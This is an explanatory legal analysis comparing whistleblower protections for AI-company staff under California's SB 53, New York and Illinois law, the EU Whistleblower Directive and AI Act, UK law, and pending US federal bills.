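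Luskin notes that it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority under SB 53. The law's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so it probably does not cover the communications with METR for which Tomek Korbak says OpenAI fired him in October 2026. The list also omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers must send their incident reports there.

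A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a protected disclosure. This would invalidate part of an agreement like the one OpenAI gave departing staff in 2024, at least for people who sign while they are still employees. The ban covers only agreements that block reports to the listed recipients or reports that section 1102.5 protects, so a company can still forbid its staff to discuss a dangerous test result with a newspaper. Bloomberg Government describes the ban too broadly, as covering agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

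Frontier developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can post a notice in the workplace or send each covered employee a written notice every year and have the employee acknowledge it. An acknowledged notice could help an employee prove that the company regarded them as covered, so a cautious company has a reason to post a workplace notice instead.

Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that their information shows a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, which makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. An officer or director accused in a report is excluded from this sharing.

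LawAI points out that employees need only good faith to use the reporting channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them. Employees could realistically lose their anonymity when only four or five people have seen a test result.

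In court, SB 53 uses the same contributing-factor test as section 1102.5. The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that could stop or reverse a dismissal while the case continues. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee whose equity vests in installments could gain more from keeping the job during a long case than from winning damages at the end.

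Under SB 53, a court may award legal fees to an employee who wins. The law does not mention back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and Luskin expects lawsuits over what employees can recover. But LawAI says that an employee who sues would be entitled to damages. SB 53 adds to the remedies in other laws, and Luskin argues that some employees may do better with an older claim, in which California courts award damages for dismissals that violate public policy. SB 53 does not stop companies from sending these disputes to private arbitration.

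The act sets no penalty of its own for retaliation. LawAI takes the maximum to be the $10,000 per violation that already applied under the Labor Code. A large developer can owe up to $1 million if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading safety statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes and $1 million in less than a day. If it concealed an incident and then fired the employee who noticed, the penalty for the concealment could be 100 times the penalty for the firing. Smaller frontier developers do not face the $1 million penalty.

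### The September 2025 amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, the San Francisco Public Press reported in December 2025. Amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill, restricted the new protection to covered employees and narrowed what they could report. The final bill also did not require outside audits, and its maximum fine for catastrophic incidents was $1 million, down from $10 million.

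That June, the governor's expert group had recommended that lawmakers consider protecting contractors and other third parties as well as employees. Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the Public Press. Ganz and Koch are most concerned about the outside organizations that evaluate models, whose protection lawmakers also cut at the last minute. These organizations don't rely on the developer for a salary, but a confidentiality agreement can prevent them from telling a regulator what they found.

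California's law protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt, so some of the criticism goes too far. The Public Press reported that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt, but the requirement that harm has already occurred appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines who counts as a covered employee, not what that employee may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause, but the law requires reasonable grounds, which is much less than proof. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that it protected reports made before harm occurs, and the enacted text supports him.

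Wiener also said that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that may not be illegal. This protection was new for California's AI companies, but New York had protected reports of dangers that break no law since 2022. The Public Press found similar protection in federal laws for aviation, railroads and the motor industry. Those laws also cover contractors.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the official analysis of the final bill, lists Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, as one of three sponsors. Encode's Sunny Gandhi argued for a narrower law, telling the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. He also said the sponsors took seriously the companies' concern for their trade secrets. LawAI argues more convincingly that people who work on these risks can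 judge them best and are likely to send the government better-informed reports. A small state office could waste a lot of time on warnings from people who have misunderstood a test.

The trade-secret argument is weaker because protected reports go to officials or to people inside the company, and the state can keep them confidential. The reasonable-cause requirement could also have filtered out poor reports without excluding anyone because of their job. An engineer who trains models may understand a dangerous result as well as the colleague whose job is to assess it, and contractors who test models for dangerous behavior do the work that is supposed to justify special protection.

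It is not clear who asked for which change. Gandhi said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider how protected insiders could harm them. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and said Anthropic, which later supported the law, had given technical assistance. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved.

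### New York and Illinois

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have protected all of a large developer's employees, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the most serious risks. They could have reported those risks to the company or the attorney general even if the company was complying with the law. The bill's threshold was higher than California's, at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

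New York's governor signed a later version of the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and signed an amendment replacing it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no employee section, does not require an anonymous reporting channel, and does not ban contracts that block reports. It preserves people's rights under other laws, and New York is relying on section 740 of its Labor Law to protect AI staff.

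Section 740 has no casualty threshold. If the safety researcher, the marketing employee and an individual contractor all worked in New York, each could be protected for reporting the danger to 40 people, provided that it was substantial and specific. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* shows that the section applies whether or not the report is part of the person's job, so a company cannot argue that a safety tester was only doing their job. The RAISE Act will also give staff more violations to report, because from January it will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

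New York employees therefore lost less protection than it might seem when the original section was removed. They are still worse off than Californians because section 740 normally requires them to raise the matter with their employer first and has no contributing-factor test.

Illinois copied much of California's approach. The governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists enhanced internal whistleblower reporting among the law's distinctive features. New York's act has nothing similar. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's rules for the anonymous channel almost word for word. It also uses the same definition of a covered employee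 and the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients.

The Illinois act leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and legal fees, and gives individuals no right to sue over violations. A covered employee who suffers retaliation would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

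That older law is broader. It already protects any employee who believes in good faith that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and who reports it to a government agency, a supervisor, an officer or a board member. In Chicago, it would protect both the researcher and the marketing employee if they reported the danger facing 40 people. For them, the main benefits of the new covered-employee section are the anonymous channel, the notice of rights and the ban on contracts that block reports.

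SB 315 also adds a sentence to the Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation against any employee who, in good faith, discloses or threatens to disclose a violation of the AI law. The act's main provisions each specify who may receive a report, but the new sentence does not. Read literally, it could protect an employee who reports a violation to a journalist or an outside evaluator, which neither SB 53 nor section 740 does. A company would surely argue that the legislature did not intend this, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

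Illinois does not require large developers to have a published framework or an annual outside audit until January 1, 2028, so employees cannot report a breach of either duty before then. The act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports made under section 30 from public records requests, but the employee provisions are in section 20. Unless a court corrects the mistake, employees cannot be certain that the state would keep their reports confidential.

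### Reports and enforcement so far

On September 17, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked people who work at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices. They can do so anonymously through her office's whistleblower portal. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the appeal was open to any worker with inside knowledge and did not name a company or investigation. James said her office could already act on violations of the state's data-security law and on hacking, fraud and breaches of privacy, without waiting for the RAISE Act. In November she set up a unit to handle such cases. It will enforce the new duties on developers from January, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

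Anyone can report through the portal, but it gives them no new protection. This matters most for staff in California. A San Francisco engineer who tells James about a violation of law may have protection under section 1102.5. For a danger that breaks no law, SB 53 protects a report to "the Attorney General", which almost certainly means California's, so an engineer who reports such a danger to James may have no real defense except anonymity.

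California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken the first major action against a frontier developer. At the end of September, his office subpoenaed OpenAI in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 15 he sued the company, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The case is unlikely to settle who counts as a covered employee, because it concerns OpenAI's treatment of the public rather than of its employees.

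Devin Kim is suing xAI in a California state court. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that some of his warnings concerned discriminatory bias. Those warnings would not meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and Kim could use the act's new rights only if he was a covered employee. No court is known to have ruled on SB 53's employee provisions.

Even a report that reaches the right office can achieve little. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies by AIWI, which Koch founded, in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Respondents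 may be more worried than their colleagues, and they answered before New York had its new unit.

The first official evidence from California should come in 2027, when the attorney general must start producing an annual report, from January 1, with anonymous, combined information about the covered-employee reports the office has reviewed. The annual report need not include warnings that employees raised only inside their companies, or reports from the many employees whom SB 53 does not cover.

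## How are AI employees protected in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

An AI engineer in Dublin, Paris or London generally has broader protection than one in San Francisco. European Union law covers contractors, job applicants and whistleblowers' relatives, and it sometimes protects people who go to the press. But its common rules protect only reports about breaches of EU law, which can leave out reports about a danger that breaks no rule. British law covers reports about such dangers, but AI staff there have no obvious regulator to report to.

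### The Whistleblower Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that member states had to write into their own laws by December 2021. An employee in Paris would therefore sue under French law, which may offer more protection than the Directive requires but not less.

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It covers former staff, and applicants who learn of a breach while being recruited. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, and anyone who helps the whistleblower in confidence. By contrast, SB 53 gives its strongest rights only to covered employees.

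The Directive also protects companies connected with the whistleblower. If a tester at an outside evaluation firm reports an AI developer and the developer cancels the firm's contract in response, the cancellation counts as retaliation. Both the tester and the firm could then bring a claim.

To be protected, whistleblowers must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. They can report to their employer or go straight to a national authority. Employers with 50 or more workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Authorities have similar deadlines but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

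Going public is also protected if one of these conditions applies:

- the person has already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action before the deadline;
- the person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible;
- the person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the company may destroy evidence.

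Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call protection for public disclosure "unprecedented in the US" and advise American lawmakers against adopting it. "Unprecedented" is slightly too strong, because US federal employees are sometimes protected when they take information to the press. Staff at private AI companies have no comparable protection, except perhaps in Illinois.

In court, employees only have to prove that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". This is easier for the employee than the American contributing-factor test, which requires some evidence linking the report to the punishment. But the employer's task may also be easier, because the Directive does not require clear and convincing evidence. A company that dismissed someone for a real breach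 of its information policy might do better in a European court than under SB 53.

No contract can waive the Directive's rights or force a dispute into private arbitration. Whistleblowers are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to expose a breach. An agreement like OpenAI's 2024 release could not bar an employee in the EU from making a protected report. But an engineer who copied a whole code repository to prove one missed safety test could still be liable for copying the rest, and the Directive gives no immunity for obtaining documents through a crime such as hacking.

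### When the AI Act came under the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, has applied the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act since August 2, 2026. Amendments to the Act came into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), left Article 87 unchanged but postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until those rules apply, an employee who reports that a system doesn't meet them is reporting a future breach. The Directive covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", but a company with a year left to comply could dispute that a breach is that likely.

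Employees can also report violations of a ban that the amendments added. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if the provider intended this use or failed to take reasonable precautions against it.

*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that before August 2026, people who reported breaches of the AI Act relied mainly on confidentiality. They had legal protection only if the same facts involved another covered subject, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. For instance, an employee who reported that a developer was training a model on unlawfully collected medical records could have claimed protection because the report also concerned privacy.

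AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) argued that the Directive already covered the whole AI Act because the Act is a product-safety law. This is doubtful, because the Directive covers product safety through a list of named laws, and the AI Act contains no provision adding it to that list. The argument still matters to anyone who reported before August and lost their job.

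Protection may still vary between countries, because a directive does not by itself bind private employers and some national whistleblower laws list the EU laws they cover. If a country has not added the AI Act to its list, an employee could argue that Article 87 applies anyway because it is part of a regulation, but the employer could contest this.

### Does EU law cover a danger that breaks no rule?

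Suppose the engineer who found that an unreleased model helps novices make a pathogen works in the EU. If the company plans to release the model there without safeguards, the engineer can probably report a likely breach of the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from biological weapons. According to METR, this duty generally applies to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations that are or will be deployed in the EU. Companies would therefore violate EU law in many dangerous situations where they would break no law in California.

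The duty may not apply if the company uses the model only internally, or if the model is well below the computing threshold. The engineer could then argue that the company is defeating the purpose of a rule, which the Directive treats as a breach even when the conduct is lawful. Stopping a training run just below the threshold to avoid the safety duties might count. A general fear that the model is dangerous would not be enough, because the engineer has to identify the rule whose purpose the company is defeating.

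National law can fill this gap. Ireland protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, and France protects those who report a threat to the general interest, even if no one has broken a law. Several American developers run their European business from Dublin, and Mistral is based in Paris, so many of Europe's AI employees have this wider protection, though those in countries that adopted only the EU minimum do not.

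### The AI Office's reporting channel

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened a channel for whistleblowers on November 24, 2025. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to submit a report and supporting documents in any EU language without giving their names. The office can ask questions through a secure online inbox, and the whistleblower can answer them anonymously.

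AIWI, which advised on the channel's policies, says that three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, but it acknowledges that it can't verify these safeguards in practice. Pingen reports that the office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It should then give feedback on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority, so an employee who gets no appropriate response in that time could probably go public and still be protected.

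The office also invites reports through this channel about other activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. Article 87 does not protect all of these reports, so an employee could make one and have no claim if their employer retaliated.

The Commission's page on the tool gives no figures for reports received or investigations opened. Each year, member states must send the Commission any statistics they have on reports to their own authorities, but the Directive places no such duty on the AI Office.

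The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce their duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers can be fined for misleading answers, so an employee who knows that an answer is false has a clear breach to report.

The Digital Omnibus also lets the office inspect business premises, copy records and question staff when it investigates certain AI systems. These include systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. But the premises must be in the EU, and most leading developers do their main work in California. The office depends on companies and their employees for information about what happens there.

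### What the Code of Practice asks of companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the AI Act's voluntary Code of Practice, but Meta has not. Signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. METR's examples of this include not retaliating against employees who give competent authorities information about systemic risks, and telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy.

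The Code could help where the Directive does not, because a systemic risk can exist even if the company has broken no rule. The Code also isn't limited to staff in Europe. But it gives employees no right to sue. The AI Office could treat retaliation as evidence that a signatory was not following the Code, but this would not restore an employee's job or equity.

### An engineer in California reports to Brussels

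Suppose an engineer in San Francisco works for a frontier developer that sells its model in the EU. The engineer finds that the company left an alarming test result out of its safety report to the AI Office, and submits the result through the office's reporting channel. The company identifies the engineer and fires them.

The engineer was entitled to use the channel and to have their identity kept confidential. The office could investigate the company, because the model is on sale in Europe. But *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, points out that the office has no power to protect American workers from retaliation. AIWI and METR both say the Directive protects people whose employment contracts are governed by EU law, and this engineer's contract almost certainly isn't.

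California law offers little more protection. SB 53's list of recipients does not include an office in Brussels. Section 1102.5 covers reports to a government agency, but only about suspected violations of American law. The engineer could argue that the omission also broke SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a court would then have to decide whether a foreign regulator counts as a government agency.

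The company could try to sue the engineer for revealing the confidential test result, as well as fire them. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, and SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts would help only if a court found that section 1102.5 protected the report.

The engineer would be safer reporting the same facts to California's attorney general first. If that report contributed to the dismissal, the engineer could have a claim under state law, although the company would argue that it fired the engineer only for the report to Brussels. According to AIWI, American staff may also qualify for protection through the SEC, but only by a separate procedure. A colleague in Dublin with an Irish contract could send the same document to the AI Office with the Directive's full protection.

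### The United Kingdom

The EU Directive does not apply in the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which Parliament inserted into the Employment Rights Act 1996, protects workers who reasonably believe that a report is in the public interest and tends to show one of these things:

- a criminal offense;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
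- a miscarriage of justice;
- a danger to anyone's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

Sexual harassment became a separate subject in April 2026.

The danger does not have to be illegal or threaten a minimum number of people, so a DeepMind researcher could report a model that might kill 40 people. But the researcher must reasonably believe that someone's health or safety has been, is being or is "likely" to be endangered. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an appeal tribunal interpreted "likely" in this part of the law as more probable than not. That test is easier to meet for a faulty machine than for an AI model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The researcher could argue that a model already in use is endangering people even if the worst outcome is improbable.

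Workers in Britain can report to their employer, a legal adviser or a prescribed person, meaning a body the government has listed for a particular subject. The Information Commissioner is listed for data protection, and the Health and Safety Executive for dangers connected with work. Members of Parliament can receive reports on any listed subject. In 2025 the list included no general AI regulator, because Britain had none, and it did not include the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Staff may therefore be unable to safely report a dangerous test result to the Institute, even though it is the British body that best understands such results.

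Reports to anyone else, including journalists, must meet stricter conditions. Workers must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably. Normally, they must also have already reported the matter or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, though the law relaxes this last condition for exceptionally serious matters. A breach of foreign law counts as a breach of a legal obligation, so a researcher in London can tell a manager that a model violates the EU AI Act. A report to the AI Office would have to meet the stricter conditions, because the office is not a prescribed person.

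British law protects fewer people than the Directive. It covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not job applicants, the genuinely self-employed or whistleblowers' relatives. Any agreement is void insofar as it prevents a protected disclosure.

UK employment tribunals can award unlimited compensation, which matters for staff with valuable equity. A dismissed employee who applies within seven days can also ask for their pay to continue until the hearing, but must show that the claim is likely to succeed. A dismissal claim succeeds only if the report was the sole or main reason for the dismissal. For lesser punishments, the report need only have had a material influence on the employer's decision. An employer with a plausible second reason can therefore defend a dismissal more easily than a demotion, and more easily than it could under the Directive or SB 53.

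The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for extending the time limit for tribunal claims from three months to six. Members of Parliament and peers have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower, which would set standards and support whistleblowers. In March 2025, Lord Holmes reintroduced a bill to create an AI Authority, which ministers could add to the list of prescribed persons. Neither proposal had become law by the end of 2025. Adding the AI Security Institute to the list would be simpler, because ministers can do this without a new act of Parliament.

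## What would the bills before the US Congress change for AI employees?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in 2025, would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report serious dangers from AI. It has no casualty threshold and would leave state laws in place. Of the bills before Congress, it would do the most for a San Francisco engineer who reports a dangerous but lawful model.

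The broader AI bills of 2026 appear to offer employees less protection. An early draft of one bill protected only reports of illegal conduct. It would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, including California's training-data law, AB 2013.

All these bills are still proposals. Any that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

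### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the Senate as S.1792, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the House version, H.R.3460.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. Their employer does not have to be an AI developer, so a nurse could use the bill to report that a hospital was ignoring a diagnostic model's dangerous errors. Workers could report:

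- a violation of any federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a state-of-the-art AI system.

A reasonable belief is enough for all of these. An employee could report, for example, that a developer had infringed copyright by training a model on pirated books. The security clause might have covered Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him over a memo to its board about weak security. But the bill requires an internal report to go to the employee's supervisor or to someone "working for" the company, and OpenAI could have argued that board members do not work for it.

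Employees could also report to the US attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. The bill does not require the agency to be federal, as Sarbanes-Oxley does, so a report to California's attorney general would probably count. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators, so Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI fired him over his communications with the evaluator METR, could not have based a claim on those communications alone.

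The procedure resembles that of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees would file a complaint with the Labor Department, the contributing-factor test would apply, and they could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Employees who won would get their jobs back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force employees into arbitration first. SB 53 does not stop companies from requiring arbitration.

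An employee could sue up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after learning the key facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, interpret this as allowing a suit until the later of the first two dates. The bill does not say so explicitly, but the ten-year limit would have no purpose if six years were always the maximum.

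But an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing, and the deadline for that complaint is much shorter. The bill adopts the complaint procedures of a federal aviation-safety law, which allows 90 days, half as long as Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who waited a year to complain would probably lose the claim, regardless of the deadline for lawsuits.

### When has a company failed to respond?

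The bill protects a report about a danger only if the employee reasonably believes that the response to it has been inadequate. Gitau and colleagues, writing for AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, say this condition has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The statute for federal government employees protects reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of the response. Gitau and colleagues fear that employees would have to prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could defeat a claim by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

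The reasonable-belief standard applies to the company's response as well as the danger. Suppose a test shows that a model helps people make chemical weapons, and the company adds a filter that a researcher gets around in an hour. The researcher would need good grounds for thinking the filter was inadequate, but would not have to prove it.

The condition is a bigger problem for employees who speak up early. Suppose the researcher finds the result on Monday, tells a manager on Tuesday and is fired on Wednesday. The company had not had time to respond by Tuesday. Its lawyers could therefore argue that the researcher had reported a danger but no failure, so the researcher would have been safer waiting until the company had mishandled the problem.

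There is still a reasonable case for the condition. Developers test models partly to find dangerous abilities, so alarming results are normal. An agency learns little from a report about a problem the company is already fixing, and the condition reserves protection for reports of problems the company neglects. Congress could keep the condition for reports to outsiders and drop it for internal reports, where a first warning is most useful.

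### State violations and outside evaluators

The bill would not protect employees who report violations of state law alone. A developer that publishes a false summary of its training data may violate AB 2013, but an employee who reports this would be protected only if they also pointed to a federal violation, such as fraud. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws because states have legislated faster than Congress, though they acknowledge that this would add legal complications.

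The omission has little effect on most employees in California, because section 1102.5 already protects them when they report violations of state law. It matters more for contractors, whom that section excludes. The federal bill would protect a contractor who reported a skipped safety test only if the contractor reasonably believed that the company was also neglecting a danger or breaking a federal law.

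The federal bill would protect people who report dangers much more broadly than SB 53 does. SB 53 does not protect someone who reports a chemical-weapon danger that threatens 40 people if the company has broken no law. The federal bill would protect a safety researcher, a marketing employee or a contractor who reported it, provided they reasonably believed that the company was neglecting the danger.

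Outside evaluators would get less protection than employees. METR's staff, for example, are employed by METR and may receive no pay from the developer whose model they test. Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill would not protect them from that developer. This is probably right if the developer retaliates in the most likely way, by cutting off METR's access to its models. If the developer instead pressed METR to dismiss a researcher, the researcher could cite the bill's ban on "indirect" retaliation, but a court might find that the developer was not an employer for this purpose. The proposed amendment would cover any person or organization with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with a developer.

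### Proposed amendments and the case for the present text

Gitau and colleagues support the bill and want Congress to pass it, preferably in a stronger form. They would remove the condition about the company's response and add state violations and outside evaluators. They also propose to:

- count equity as part of back pay;
- presume that a punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise;
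- allow injunctions that protect an employee's job during the case;
- forbid agreements that discourage protected reports;
- treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship over a report as retaliation, and let the employee stay and work in the country while a complaint is pending;
- protect people who help a colleague report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal;
- protect public disclosure if other channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious;
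- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison in the most serious cases.

The equity amendment could be worth a lot to senior staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, around half of it in equity. If such an engineer were out of work for two years and a court counted only salary as back pay, the doubled award would be about $1.1 million, roughly what the engineer lost in salary and equity together. The award would fall short if the shares had risen in the meantime. Courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts as back pay, so an employee deciding whether to report cannot know if an award would include it.

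The amendment on agreements addresses the problem that Daniel Kokotajlo faced at OpenAI. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a promise of silence against someone who makes a protected report, but the company could still ask people to sign one. Many who signed would never learn that it was unenforceable. The amendment follows SEC Rule 21F-17, under which the wording of an agreement can itself be a violation.

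The best argument for keeping the bill's current text is that it already fills the largest gap in American law and has support from both parties. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) found that the bill met almost all of its published criteria for such a law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the "gold standard" for federal AI whistleblower legislation. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and that courts have not read it to require a catastrophe. Adding prison terms and fines based on worldwide revenue would give companies a much stronger reason to oppose the bill. The filing deadline and the treatment of equity would be easier to fix, since each needs only a sentence.

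The bill has support from both parties but has not left committee. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee the day it was introduced. Only one of the committee's 23 members is a cosponsor. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

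### The Great American AI Act and state laws

In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. In exchange, it would have displaced some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft was a considerable concession by Obernolte, who had supported a 2025 proposal to suspend most state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place.

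The draft borrowed from earlier bipartisan bills on whistleblower protection, among other subjects, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But it left out the most valuable part of Grassley's bill, which was protection for people who report dangers. Bullock found that the draft protected only people who reported violations of federal law, which most frontier staff can already do safely under California law. Parshall's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) viewed the draft more favorably because its protections covered the whole industry, could not be signed away and had no expiry date. Trahan's office told critics that it might add protection for reports of dangers.

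The draft would have preempted any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the laws she expected this to affect. According to the document, the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, replacing them with national rules. It would simply preempt AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on marking AI-generated content.

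Trahan's office objected that AB 2013 applies to developers of every size, including startups and open-source projects, and preferred to require transparency only from frontier developers. But it did not describe a federal version of the training-data summary, so while the preemption lasted, neither California nor federal law would have required even the largest developers to publish one.

A court would not have to follow the office's list. Bullock points out that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would have no firm precedent. AB 2013 could be a close case because it requires a summary when a developer makes a model available to Californians, and the draft preserved state laws about offering and distributing models.

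The effect on employees would have varied by state. The draft preserved general labor laws, so California's section 1102.5, New York's section 740 and Illinois's Whistleblower Act would have remained in force. SB 53's employee provisions were more likely to be preempted because they apply only to frontier developers, and Trahan's office included whistleblower protection among the standards it wanted to make federal. If a court found those provisions preempted, a safety researcher in San Francisco could no longer safely report lawful activity that endangered 60 people, though one in New York or Chicago still could. Most frontier employees work in California, so the draft could have reduced protection for many of the people it was meant to help.

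### The FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. Parshall reports that the new bill narrowed the preemption to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary again named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Parshall does not list AB 2013 among them, but a developer could argue that its requirement to publish a training-data summary is a transparency rule.

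The July bill had no whistleblower provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. Parshall found one in the bill's confidential incident channel, which would accept reports from any member of the public, but concluded that employees who used it "can't keep their job afterward". This is too pessimistic for employees in California, where section 1102.5 would protect them if they reported to the government that a company had violated the new federal act. But it fairly describes the risk for contractors, and for many employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

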